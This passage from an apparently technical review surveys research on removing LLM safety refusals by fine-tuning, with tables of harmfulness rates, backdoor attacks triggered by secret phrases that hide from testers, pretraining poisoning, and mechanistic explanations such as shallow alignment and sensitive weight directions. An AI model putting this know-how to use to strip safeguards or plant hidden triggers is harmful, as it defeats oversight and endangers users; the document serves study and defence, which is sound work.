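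Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, on 340 examples. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 4 of 59 test prompts (6.8%) before fine-tuning and 56 of them (94.9%) afterwards. The model remained about as capable as before, with its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, falling only from 82.0% to 81.3%. The researchers estimated that the whole process would cost less than $245.

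The team's dataset contained 340 examples, but GPT-4 may have needed far fewer. The 94.9% rate is based on only 59 prompts, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 86% and 98%. A person judged the answers and counted them as harmful even when they came with a warning, which is a looser standard than counting only answers with the worst score. The test prompts also came from the same sources as the training prompts. When Zhan and colleagues wrote 16 harder requests on other subjects, the fine-tuned model answered 10 of them directly, so its refusals had weakened well beyond the training data but had not disappeared.

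Both teams told OpenAI about their results before publication, and OpenAI then began filtering some harmful training prompts. The 2023 figures describe how the models responded to training, but someone who uploaded the same data later might not have been able to train on it.

### Newer models

Researchers have since used training on ten harmful examples to test defences. *RefusalGuard* proposes one such defence and compares models with and without it. After training on ten examples without the defence, Gemma-2-9B, an open-weight model from Google, failed to refuse 67.5% to 74.0% of harmful requests, depending on which of three benchmarks was used, and Llama-3.1-8B failed to refuse 69.0% to 75.0%. With the defence, the rates for both models were about 1% to 3%, which the paper describes as comparable to those of the original aligned models.

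In the same experiments, 65.5% to 69.0% of responses received the worst harm score, a measure closer to the one Qi and colleagues used. That is higher than the 50.0% for Llama 2 after ten examples in 2023, but the training examples, test requests and training method were all different, so the comparison does not show that newer Llama models are easier to redirect. The reported shares are also identical for Gemma and Llama on each of the three benchmarks, although the two models' other scores differ. This would be an unlikely coincidence, and it could be a reporting error.

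Hossain and colleagues tested larger models with 64 harmful examples and scored the responses with StrongREJECT, which rates each one from 0 to 1 based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. Llama-3-70B-Instruct averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version under the same kind of attack. Qwen3-32B averaged 0.86, compared with 0.81 for Qwen3-8B. So the larger models were no harder to redirect than the smaller ones. For each large model, the researchers tried 30 training configurations and reported the one that did the most harm while keeping the model capable. The scores therefore show what a persistent attacker could achieve, and a single attempt would usually do less damage.

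| Study | Model | Harmful examples | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 | Harmfulness rate | 1.8% | 88.8% |
| | | 50 | | 1.8% | 87.0% |
| | | 100 | | 1.8% | 91.8% |
| | Llama-2-7b-Chat | 10 | Harmfulness rate | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| | | 50 | | 0.3% | 80.3% |
| | | 100 | | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| Zhan and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-4 | 340 | Harmful answers, judged by a person | 6.8% | 94.9% |
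| *RefusalGuard*, 2026 | Gemma-2-9B | 10 | Requests not refused | about 3% or less | 67.5–74.0% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | Requests not refused | about 3% or less | 69.0–75.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, 2026 | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 64 | StrongREJECT, 0 to 1 | – | 0.93 |
| | Qwen3-32B | 64 | StrongREJECT, 0 to 1 | – | 0.86 |

The table covers supervised fine-tuning only, so it leaves out Microsoft's result with a single prompt, which came from reinforcement learning.

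The probability that a model begins its response with a refusal shows the change more directly. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) reports this probability for five code-writing models, estimated from 22 common refusal openings. Harmful fine-tuning lowered it from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07, a shift of at least 2.7 and at most 5.9 in log-odds. The toy model in the previous section needed a similar shift, 4.6, to go from refusing 99% of the time to refusing half the time.

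### Why scores from different studies are hard to compare

Scores are harder to compare across studies than the number of examples. A model that complies with a vague answer and a warning would count as a success for Zhan and colleagues, count as a failure under the harmfulness rate, and get a score somewhere in between on StrongREJECT.

Some researchers detect refusals by searching responses for phrases such as "I can't help with that". *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) warns that this method misses refusals by fine-tuned models, because training changes how a model words them. A fine-tuned model can therefore look less safe than it is. The number of missed refusals depends on the model's style, so the error can differ between two models in the same experiment.

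A model can also score lower on StrongREJECT because it writes worse answers, rather than because it refuses more often. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, Qwen3-0.6B-Base averaged 0.76 across malicious attacks and the much larger Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 0.84, but the two refused at nearly the same rate (12% and 10%). Most of the difference in score arose because the small model's responses were less specific and less convincing.

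These problems hardly affect the main result, because no plausible error in judging could turn a harmfulness rate of 1.8% into 88.8%. They matter much more for small differences, such as whether one model needs 10 examples and another needs 20.

### How harm grows with the dataset

The table above has too few dataset sizes to show how harm builds up. Ham, Choi and colleagues (2025) give more detail in *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough*. They were developing a defence for companies that fine-tune models on customers' data, and they also fine-tuned an undefended model for comparison. They started from Llama 3 8B before any safety training and taught it to refuse, using 5,000 harmful prompts with refusals and 5,000 harmless prompts with helpful answers. Then they fine-tuned it on simulated customer data, which mixed school math problems with harmful examples. A classifier judged the model's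 responses to 1,000 harmful prompts.

When 10% of the customer data was harmful, the share of harmful responses rose from 16.2% with 1,000 examples to 63.2% with 2,500. The researchers also kept the total at 1,000 and varied the harmful share. Arranged by the number of harmful examples, the two sets of results are:

| Harmful examples | Harmless examples | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 2.2% |
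| 100 | 900 | 16.2% |
| 150 | 1,350 | 38.7% |
| 200 | 1,800 | 55.7% |
| 250 | 2,250 | 63.2% |
| 300 | 700 | 57.3% |
| 500 | 500 | 71.3% |

The growth is uneven. The first 100 harmful examples add 14 percentage points, the next 50 add 22.5, and the 50 after that add 17. The last 50 before the total reaches 2,500 add only 7.5. A provider that tested its safeguards with 100 harmful examples and found modest damage could badly underestimate the damage from 200.

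The extra harmless examples did not protect the model. It gave more harmful responses after training on 2,500 examples, 250 of them harmful, than after training on 1,000 with 300 harmful, even though the harmful share was a third as large. One likely reason is that a larger dataset means more weight updates if the number of passes stays the same. The harmless examples could then have helped move the model away from its starting point, or at least given the harmful ones more chances to take effect.

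Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, more carefully separated the effect of the number of poisoned examples from the effect of their share of the training data. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when a secret phrase came with them. Behavior that appears only in response to a trigger is called a backdoor. The researchers varied both the number of examples that taught the backdoor and the amount of harmless data around them. Success depended mainly on the number of backdoor examples. Increasing the harmless data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference, and the same pattern appeared when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service.

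This differs somewhat from removing refusals altogether, because the model has to keep refusing when the phrase is absent. Qi and colleagues had tried a version of it with 100 harmful examples and 100 ordinary refusals. GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate was 63.3% with the phrase and 4.2% without it. The backdoor was less reliable than training only on openly harmful examples, which produced a rate of 91.8%, but testers who didn't use the phrase would have seen almost no harmful behavior.

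Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models of between 600 million and 13 billion parameters produce gibberish after a trigger, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 documents, the attack failed. These experiments tested gibberish, so the figure of 250, which is often cited in discussions of how easily data can corrupt a model, doesn't directly indicate how many examples it takes to overturn refusals.

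If the number of harmful examples matters more than their share, a rule that limits the harmful share of an upload is weak protection. One percent of a 100,000-example dataset is 1,000 examples, many times what the 2023 experiments needed. The share can still matter in some settings. Hossain and colleagues ran a weaker version of their attack, with short training and only 2% harmful data. Qwen3-8B reached a StrongREJECT score of 0.56 instead of 0.81, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 0.39 instead of 0.83. When training is short, a small share also means that the model sees few harmful examples, so this result is compatible with the idea that the number of harmful examples determines the outcome.

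The harmless part of a mixture still has some influence. Ham and colleagues kept 100 harmful examples among 1,000 and replaced the math problems with other tasks:

| Task in the other 900 examples | Harmful responses |
|---|---|
| School math problems | 19.5% |
| Sorting news stories by topic | 26.8% |
| Judging whether film reviews are positive | 41.7% |

The figure for math differs from the 16.2% above even though the setup appears to be the same, which gives some idea of how much results vary between experiments. The figure for film reviews is more than twice the figure for math. The judge may account for part of this gap, since a model trained to answer in one word may also give one-word answers to harmful requests. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that safety judgments become unreliable when a fine-tuned model's responses are incoherent. Results also varied by model. With math problems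 as the harmless part, Gemma 2 9B gave harmful responses to 26.1% of the prompts and Qwen2 7B to 11.3%.

All these rates are far below those in the first table. Llama 2 had a harmfulness rate of 80.0% after training on 100 harmful examples alone, while Llama 3 gave harmful responses to 16.2% of prompts after training on 100 harmful examples mixed with 900 math problems. The models, their safety training and the judges all differed, so we can't tell how much of the gap is due to the mixing. For the same reason, a count such as "100 examples" can't be compared directly between experimental setups.

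### Ordinary harmless data

Companies that fine-tune a model in good faith rarely include harmful examples, but the model may still become less safe. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned their two models on three widely used datasets, each with thousands of examples. Alpaca and Dolly contain general instructions with helpful answers, and LLaVA-Instruct contains questions about images.

| Model | Dataset | Harmfulness rate before | After |
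|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

The starting rates vary because the researchers tested each model with each dataset's own standing instructions. The models became less safe in every case, but thousands of harmless examples did much less damage than ten harmful ones. In both models and with every dataset, refusals of requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than other refusals. More aggressive training settings generally made the damage worse, so a developer who chooses settings carelessly runs a greater risk than a careful one using the same data.

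Qi and colleagues wrote ten examples that were meant to weaken refusals but contained nothing harmful, and none of the moderation tools they tried flagged any of them. Training on these examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 0% to as much as 87.3%, almost the same as with ten openly harmful examples. The result depended heavily on how long training lasted, and the shortest of three reported runs raised the rate to only 7.3%. With 100 openly harmful examples, the length of training made little difference.

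Results for newer models are mixed. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on harmless data. The fine-tuned model still refused more often than the open-weight models in the same study, but its answers could be more toxic than before. For example, after training on the Dolly dataset, it wrote a threat to kill someone for voting. The original model never wrote such a threat in their tests.

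*Safety Offset Learning*, published in October 2026, found much less damage from ordinary data. In its experiments, a judge rated responses from 1, a clear refusal, to 5, explicit harmful help. After training on a cleaned version of Alpaca, three newer models averaged between 1.00 and 1.13 on AdvBench, a standard set of 520 harmful prompts. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, had scored 1.01 before training, so its score barely changed. Training on openly harmful data raised the three models' scores to between 4.59 and 4.74. The kind of innocuous-looking data that Qi and colleagues had used to redirect GPT-3.5 Turbo also had little effect, with scores between 1.00 and 1.26.

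Newer models may not be immune to harmless data. On a second set of prompts, the two Llama models scored almost 1.7 after training on the cleaned Alpaca data, so AdvBench may be an easy test. Hossain and colleagues searched for the most damaging training configuration for both harmless and malicious fine-tuning, and found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average StrongREJECT score was 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after malicious fine-tuning. A developer who follows a standard recipe would probably do less harm, but might not know which settings are dangerous.

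### Two conditions for damage from harmless data

*Safety Offset Learning* also offers an explanation of when harmless data does serious damage. Harmful fine-tuning teaches a model to answer prompts that it would have refused. Harmless data can do the same if it includes helpful answers to harmless prompts that the model wrongly refuses. The damage then depends on whether the model learns to refuse less in general or only to answer those particular prompts.

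The experiments indicate that a few examples can remove a model's refusals broadly only if two conditions hold. First, training must require a large change, so the aligned model must often refuse the training prompts before training. Second, the model must not be able to fit the data by a shortcut, such as answering only when a prompt shares some superficial feature with the training prompts. A model that finds a shortcut learns a narrow exception and still refuses other prompts.

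The clearest evidence comes from pairs of datasets with the same harmless answers. In one pair, Llama-3.1-8B initially refused 94% of the prompts in the first dataset and 91% of those in the second, so both required about the same change, but only the first allowed a shortcut. The model failed to refuse 5% of the AdvBench prompts after training on the first dataset and 69% after training on the second. Removing the shortcut was not enough by itself. A third dataset also allowed no shortcut, but the model initially refused only 33% of its prompts, and after training on it the model failed to refuse 11% of the AdvBench prompts.

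Across nine such datasets, the initial refusal rate was almost unrelated to the eventual damage (rank correlation 0.10). A developer who checked only how often a model refused the training prompts would therefore learn little about the risk. The researchers trained only one model on each dataset, so small differences may be due to chance, but chance is very unlikely to explain the gap between 5% and 69%.

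When the second condition holds, larger changes do more damage. One experiment used four versions of a dataset of 100 examples, all with the same harmless answers. Llama-3.1-8B initially refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the prompts in the four versions. After training on each, its average harm score on AdvBench was 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03 respectively. So 100 harmless examples can do measurable damage, but much less than 100 harmful ones, which left the models in the 2023 experiments with average scores above 4.5 on a similar scale.

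In datasets of 1,000 examples, raising the share that met both conditions from 10% to 100% increased the proportion of harmful prompts that the model failed to refuse from 11% to 94%, with most of the increase coming after the share passed 70%. The average harm score rose only from 1.33 to 2.47. Many responses were evidently neither refusals nor very harmful, and the researchers may also have missed some refusals because they detected them by searching for phrases. Harmless data gave little protection here too. Adding up to 2,000 ordinary examples to 1,000 of the damaging ones weakened the effect but usually left the model failing to refuse at least 79% of harmful prompts.

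This account helps explain why ordinary datasets often do little damage to newer models. In one check, Llama-3.1-8B refused only 3% of 200 Alpaca instructions before any further training, so learning to answer them required almost no change in its tendency to refuse. It is less clear why the same kind of data did so much more damage to GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023. That model may have refused more harmless prompts, or training on a much larger dataset may have weakened its refusals in some other way.

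A company could measure the first condition by running its training prompts through the model and counting the refusals. The second is harder to check, because the researchers know of no way to tell in advance whether an arbitrary dataset allows a shortcut. Screening for harmful content would not help either, since a standard safety classifier flagged none of the examples in the harmless dataset that did the most damage. For now, a company can reliably find out how its data has affected a model's refusals only by testing the model after training.

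## Why a handful of examples can change behavior on every harmful request

Training on ten examples was enough to overturn GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals of most of the 330 test requests, even though ten examples cannot cover every subject that a model refuses to help with. Training on a few requests must therefore change something that the model relies on to refuse all the others.

### A toy model of overlapping topics

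The number of examples needed depends on how much the requests have in common. To illustrate this with a toy model and invented numbers, suppose a model has a refusal score for each harmful topic, equal to its log-odds of refusing. Every score starts at 4, so the model refuses about 98% of the time, and a topic flips to compliance when its score falls below zero. Each training example lowers the score of one topic by some amount and the score of every other topic by $\rho$ times that amount. The overlap $\rho$ is 1 if the topics share everything and 0 if they share nothing.

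If $\rho = 0.5$, one example is enough, provided that training pushes its topic below −4. That topic has then dropped by more than 8, so every other topic has dropped half as far, by more than 4, and has flipped too.

If $\rho = 0.1$, the trained topic's score would have to drop by 40, to −36, before the other topics' scores reached zero. Ordinary training would stall long before that, because the gradient of the supervised loss with respect to a score is proportional to the model's remaining probability of refusing, which is about 2% at −4 and practically zero at −36.

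Ten examples on ten different topics avoid this problem. If each takes 4 points off its own topic and 0.4 off the others, an untrained topic loses $10 \times 0.4 = 4$ points and reaches zero. A trained topic loses $4 + 9 \times 0.4 = 7.6$ points and ends at about −3.6, where the model complies about 97% of the time. In general, with $k$ trained topics, each has to reach

$$-\frac{4}{k}\left(\frac{1}{\rho} - 1\right)$$

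to bring all the untrained topics to zero. If training can push a topic to about −4, the number of examples needed is therefore about $1/\rho - 1$, which is 1 for an overlap of 0.5, 9 for 0.1 and 99 for 0.01. With no overlap at all, every topic needs its own example.

We can model each topic's score as depending partly on a feature that all topics share and partly on a feature unique to that topic. The effects of different examples on the shared feature add up, while changing one topic's own feature doesn't affect other topics. If the topics instead fell into five groups that shared all their features internally and none with each other, five examples, one from each group, would be enough for 50 topics or for 5,000. The number of examples needed therefore depends on the number of independent features behind refusal, and hardly at all on the number of possible harmful requests.

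Training does not have to use the shared feature, though. In the toy model, the kind of shortcut *Safety Offset Learning* identified would change only the trained topics' own features.

### Refusals that begin with the same words

Very different refusals begin the same way. On the 330 test requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and a Gemma model began 96.7% with "I am unable". Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety training mostly changes the probabilities of these first few tokens. They call this shallow safety alignment.

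The researchers first tested base models, which have had no safety training. The Llama 2 base model gave harmful responses to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers started its responses with "I cannot", the rate dropped to 16.4%, and with "I apologize, but I cannot" it dropped to 2.1%. For the Gemma base model, the corresponding rates were 85.4%, 8.7% and 1.0%. In ordinary text, people who write "I cannot" rarely go on to do what they just declined, and the base models had evidently learned this pattern. Safety training can therefore make a model look safe by teaching it little more than how to begin its responses.

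The researchers then measured the KL divergence between aligned models and their base models at each token of harmful answers. It was much larger at the first few tokens than at later ones. This suggests that once a harmful answer is under way, an aligned model continues it much as its base model would. When given the first five tokens of a harmful answer to continue, the aligned Llama 2 model produced harmful content 42.1% of the time. With 40 tokens, the rate was 57.0%.

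Fine-tuning on harmful examples puts the most pressure on the same few tokens. An aligned model gives very low probability to a compliant opening, so the loss and its gradient are largest there. In one run with 100 harmful examples, attack success (here, the share of test requests that the model answers harmfully) rose quickly:

| Gradient steps | Attack success |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% |
| 2 | 22.4% |
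| 4 | 76.4% |
| 6 | 87.9% |

In the toy model's terms, the opening of a refusal is a feature with a large overlap. Making "I cannot" less likely after a request about malware probably makes it less likely after a request about fraud, because the model has learned to produce the same words in both cases. Limiting how much training could change the first few tokens also greatly reduced the damage, which supports the idea that those tokens matter.

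Qi and colleagues suggest that safety training stays shallow because of its data. People who write example answers for training do not start helping with a crime and then refuse halfway through, so supervised training contains no such cases. In reinforcement learning, a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never reaches the middle of a harmful answer, where it could be penalized.

Safety training concentrates on the first few tokens of a refusal, and *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical reason. Suppose that after those tokens, the base model gives each correct next token a probability above $1 - \epsilon$. The paper proves that the gradient of the next-token probabilities with respect to the weights is then smaller than $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$, where $C$ limits how strongly the weights can affect the model's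 output scores. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the limit is about $0.14C$. The model therefore learns little from the later tokens, because it already gives them high probability.

Real models meet this condition only loosely. In Lyu and colleagues' measurements on two Llama base models, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening but leveled off at around 0.5. At that value the limit is $C$, which is too large to rule anything out. The gradient of the supervised loss on a token's score is proportional to one minus the token's probability, so a token at 0.5 still gets half the gradient of one with a probability near zero. Safety training should therefore change the opening more than the rest of the response, but it can still change the rest.

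Other training methods have more effect on later tokens. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how much less probable the tokens of unsafe answers become after safety training. Between positions 20 and 100, the average reduction in log-probability was 3.3 with the baseline method and 9.0 with the new one. If these are natural logarithms, a typical token became about 27 times less probable under the baseline and about 8,100 times less probable under the new method. So even the baseline's effect was not limited to the first few tokens. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trains models to reason about safety before answering, and reports that their divergence from the base model on safety prompts stayed high throughout the response.

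Shallow safety training is evidently not the whole reason that a few examples are enough, because a model with deeper safety training can lose its refusals too. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 to return to a refusal after a harmful beginning. With five harmful tokens already in place, this model produced harmful content 2.8% of the time, compared with 42.1% for the original. It also lost less of its safety when fine-tuned on harmless data. But it remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful examples, against which it was only slightly more durable. Shared openings can still explain why damage spreads so easily from one topic to another.

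### A few sensitive directions among billions of weights

A model with 8 billion weights can change in 8 billion independent directions, each a particular combination of weight changes. If only a few of these directions affect refusals much, then refusal depends on only a few features, and the toy model would predict that a small number of examples can overturn it.

Researchers usually measure the sensitivity of each direction with the Fisher information matrix. For a small change $\Delta$ to the weights $\theta_0$ of the aligned model,

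$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\theta_0} \,\|\, \pi_{\theta_0+\Delta}) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, \Delta^\top F \Delta, \qquad F = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log \pi_{\theta_0}(y \mid x)\, \nabla \log \pi_{\theta_0}(y \mid x)^\top\big]$$

where the averages run over harmful prompts $x$ and the model's own responses $y$. Each eigenvector of $F$ is a direction, and its eigenvalue is the sensitivity. Moving the weights a distance of 0.1 changes the model's behavior by 0.5 along a direction with eigenvalue 100, but by only 0.00005 along one with eigenvalue 0.01.

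Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, estimated such matrices from 100 harmful prompts with refusals and from 100 science questions with correct answers. They analyzed each of the model's weight matrices separately and pooled the results. The most sensitive direction in each accounted for 49.1% of the total over the top 64 for refusals, compared with 27.1% for science questions. The top five accounted for 65.7% and 51.6%. Some of this difference is to be expected, because refusals resemble each other more than answers to science questions do. But that resemblance is itself a form of overlap, and it would allow a few examples to affect many requests.

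The comparison with another task matters because some measurements would look low-dimensional whatever the model had learned. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) also found a few large eigenvalues in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, using 100 safe responses. But a matrix built from 100 gradients cannot have more than 100 eigenvalues above zero, even in a model with billions of weights. They also cite earlier work in which removing a particular 3% of a model's weights destroyed its safety, while removing a random 3% had little effect. This is good evidence that safety is concentrated in a small share of the weights, although 3% of 7 billion weights is still 210 million.

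More direct evidence of overlap between topics comes from repairing a damaged model. *Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) found that the top 20 directions in each weight matrix held 86–95% of the squared size of a refusal's gradient. Training a damaged model on one refusal cut its overall attack success from 95.2% to between 0.6% and 16.4%, depending on the kind of harm the refusal addressed. A refusal about illegal activity restored almost all of the lost safety and one about malware restored less, which indicates that the overlap is uneven.

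Even if safety behavior depends on only a few directions in the weights, those directions may also affect other behavior. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for a part of the weights that serves only safety and did not find one in any of five Llama and Qwen models. They identified the directions in which each aligned model's weights differed most from its base model's. Then they fine-tuned the aligned model on either 20,000 math problems or 4,000 harmful examples and kept only the part of the weight change along those directions.

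The directions contained about the same share of the change from harmful training as of the change from math training, which suggests that they are not specific to safety. Keeping these directions preserved more of both the math gain and the harm than keeping randomly chosen ones. When the researchers trained on a mixture of math problems and harmful examples and removed the directions from the result, math ability and harmfulness fell together. In the aligned models, the strongest directions of math training also overlapped more with those of harmful training than with those of the original alignment.

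These findings are a problem for defences that try to block changes to a "safety region" of the weights without affecting useful learning, but less so for the toy model, which only requires harmful topics to overlap with each other. If refusals also share features with mathematics, training on math problems could disturb them, which would help explain the damage from harmless data. The experiments used only one useful task and looked only for linear structure, so they do not rule out a more complicated separation.

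### A theory in which curvature causes the damage

Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, even though most of that data seems unrelated to them. If the data's gradient were a random direction among billions, it would almost certainly miss the few that affect refusals, and the fine-tuning would be safe. Springer and colleagues offer a theory of how the damage happens. Their proof covers models that meet three conditions at the start of fine-tuning: safety is sensitive to only a few directions, the gradient of the new task is nearly perpendicular to them, and the loss of the new task is curved so that the gradient turns toward those directions as training proceeds.

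The argument follows the weights through training. If $g$ is the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start and $H$ is the matrix of its second derivatives, which describes the curvature, then after a short training time $t$ the weights have moved by

$$\theta(t) - \theta_0 \approx -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\, H g$$

The first term points away from the sensitive directions, but the second may point toward them. Movement along those directions then grows with $t^2$. The damage to safety grows with the square of that movement, and therefore with $t^4$:

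$$\text{damage} \gtrsim \frac{\gamma^2}{8}\, t^4$$

Here damage means the KL divergence from the aligned model on safety prompts, and $\gamma$ is the size of $Hg$ along the sensitive directions, weighted by their sensitivity.

An invented model with two weights shows how this works. Weight $a$ affects only the new task, while moving weight $b$ away from zero damages safety by $5b^2$. Let the fine-tuning loss be $-a + 0.1\,ab$, with both weights starting at zero. The gradient along $b$ is $0.1a$, which is zero at first, so only $a$ changes and a developer who checked only the first gradient would see no risk. But as $a$ grows, so does the gradient along $b$. At time 1, $a$ is about 1 and $b$ about −0.05, and the damage is 0.0125. At time 2, $b$ is about −0.2 and the damage is 0.2, which is 16 times as much.

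Openly harmful data doesn't meet the second condition, because its gradient points along the sensitive directions from the start. Movement along them then grows with $t$, and damage grows with $t^2$, which is much faster than $t^4$ when $t$ is small. The ten harmful examples that overturned GPT-3.5 Turbo almost certainly belong to this simpler case.

The variable $t$ is training time, not the number of examples. In this theory, ten examples and ten thousand examples with the same average loss would move the weights along the same path. Dataset size affects the law's prediction only if it changes the number of training steps.

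The proof also has a gap. It combines the lower bounds with an error term that may be as large as a constant times $t^3$. When $t$ is small, $t^3$ is larger than $t^4$, so the error could cancel the damage the theorem is supposed to guarantee. A more careful argument might fix this, but the proof as written does not establish the fourth-power law.

Springer and colleagues tested other parts of the theory by fine-tuning Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets, including dialogue summaries, math problems, bad medical advice and openly harmful answers. For each resulting model, they calculated an overlap score, which measures how far training had moved the weights along the directions to which safety is most sensitive. They compared this score with the average harmfulness of the model's responses, rated from 1 to 5.

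When training could change all the weights, the overlap score generally separated the more damaging datasets from the less damaging ones. The exception was a set of harmless-looking examples that earlier researchers had chosen for their effect on safety. The score did not work well for LoRA, a method that restricts training to a small set of added weights.

The same data also affected the two models very differently. Full training on 100 math problems raised Qwen's average harmfulness from 1.24 to 3.42, close to the 3.98 it reached after 100 harmful examples. The math problems raised Llama's score only from 1.11 to 1.38, while the harmful examples raised it to 4.51. Under LoRA, the same math problems left Llama at 1.10, so fine-tuning does not always cause damage.

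These results do not test the fourth-power prediction, because Springer and colleagues did not measure how damage grew over time. They also did not compute the curvature on which $\gamma$ depends, which they judged would take too much compute. The overlap score requires the weights from after training, and it would be high whether the weights had moved along the sensitive directions immediately or had curved toward them later. The results fit the idea that sensitive directions matter, but they do not show that curvature moves the weights toward those directions.

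### Harm that the model still recognizes

Guo and colleagues propose that fine-tuning leaves a model's recognition of harmful requests mostly intact but breaks the connection between that recognition and a refusal. They call this connection routing. In their account, the last few of the layers that process a prompt determine whether the model's internal representation of a harmful request leads to a refusal or an answer.

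After additional safety training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused every test request. Fine-tuning it on 100 ordinary Alpaca examples then raised attack success to 59.6%. To see what had changed, the researchers translated the model's internal state after each layer into scores for the possible first words of its response. Before this fine-tuning, the scores for refusing words rose through the later layers and overtook those for complying words. Afterward, the scores for refusing words still rose, but those for complying words rose earlier and higher.

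The researchers then ran both models on the same prompts and copied the internal state at one layer from the aligned model into the fine-tuned one. Copying the state after the last layer restored 96.9% of the aligned model's preference for refusing words. This result shows little by itself, because the model computes its next word directly from that state, so replacing it was almost bound to bring back the aligned model's choice. Copying the state at earlier layers had less effect, which is more informative. The later layers of the fine-tuned model were evidently turning similar information into a different response.

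The loss of refusals was also easy to reverse. Starting the response with "I'm sorry" reduced attack success from 59.6% to 2.1% without changing the weights. Guo and colleagues take this as evidence that the model had kept its knowledge of what is harmful. However, Qi and colleagues got similar reductions from base models with no safety training, so a refusal opening works whether or not safety training has survived.

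*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) provides better support for the idea that models can recognize harm without acting on it. In its experiments, an aligned model's internal states at certain tokens became easier to tell apart from those in harmless text as the model continued a harmful response.

Guo and colleagues also fine-tuned on 100 examples, but their results seem to conflict with *Safety Offset Learning*, where ordinary Alpaca data barely affected the same Llama model. The training procedure may explain the difference. In their experiment, the model's MMLU score fell from 63.1% to 47.2%, about three quarters of its original score, so the model would not count as successfully redirected under a rule that requires it to keep 90%. With LoRA, the same amount of data raised attack success to only 11.0%, and the MMLU score did not fall. The loss of refusals in the first case may therefore be partly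 a symptom of broader damage.

### Does harmful data have to pull against safety?

A common explanation for why harmless data can weaken a model's safety is gradient conflict, meaning that a few examples push the weights in a direction that weakens refusals, and the model would stay safe without them. Guo and colleagues tested this on three versions of Llama with different amounts of safety training. They trained the models on the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least with safety, according to either of two published ranking methods.

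The low-conflict examples identified by one method led to attack success rates of 52.7% to 54.6%, compared with 63.4% to 83.0% for random examples. Those identified by the other method led to rates of 61.8% to 70.6%, and in one of the three versions they did more damage than random examples. So conflict affects the amount of damage, but avoiding the examples with the most conflict did not prevent it. Even the examples with the least conflict may have had some conflict, so the experiment does not show what would happen with none.

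Gradients still carry useful information about which data is risky. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes a way to find examples in large training sets whose gradients align with unsafe responses. Removing the 20% of examples in a public dataset whose gradients aligned most strongly reduced the success of one automated attack by up to 22% across three model families. The attack adds specially chosen text to a prompt, so the experiment measured a different weakness from the loss of refusals on plain requests. But the result suggests that gradient direction is related to safety.

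The curvature theory is one way to reconcile these results, since under it examples with no initial conflict can still cause damage later, while examples that do conflict cause it sooner. The theory fits less well with another of Guo and colleagues' measurements. Springer and colleagues describe aligned models as lying in a sharply curved region, where small movements quickly damage safety, but Guo and colleagues found that safety training made refusals about 100 times less sensitive in most layers. After 100 harmless examples, sensitivity rose again by a factor of 11.2 in part of the last layer, compared with 1.2 in a similar test on science questions.

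Some of this flattening may come from how they measured it. Their version of the Fisher matrix uses the gradient of a fixed refusal's log-probability, and this gradient shrinks as the model becomes more certain to refuse. In a model with only two possible responses, reducing the probability of complying from 50% to 5% would make the sensitivity 100 times smaller. The later rise could likewise be a result of lost refusals rather than their cause. But lost certainty alone should have raised the sensitivity throughout the network, and it kept falling in the middle layers.

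### Which explanations can be true together

Most of these explanations concern different parts of the same process. A model's first few words often determine whether it refuses, and its last layers produce those words from what it has recognized in the request. If refusals on different topics use the same few directions in those layers, a handful of examples can change them all. Shallow safety training, low-dimensional sensitivity and broken routing could therefore all be present in one model. The curvature theory would help explain why harmless data can affect the same directions, but it isn't needed to explain the effect of openly harmful data.

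Only the number of shared features bears directly on how many examples are enough. An experiment could measure this overlap by fine-tuning a model on one kind of harm at a time and recording how much its refusals weaken on each of the others. The toy model predicts that refusals would be lost last on topics with little overlap, and that an example on a new topic would weaken refusals more than another on a topic already covered. If refusals on all topics depended on a single feature, varying the topics would make little difference. Microsoft's single-prompt experiment suggests a large overlap, since GPT-OSS-20B became more permissive in every category.

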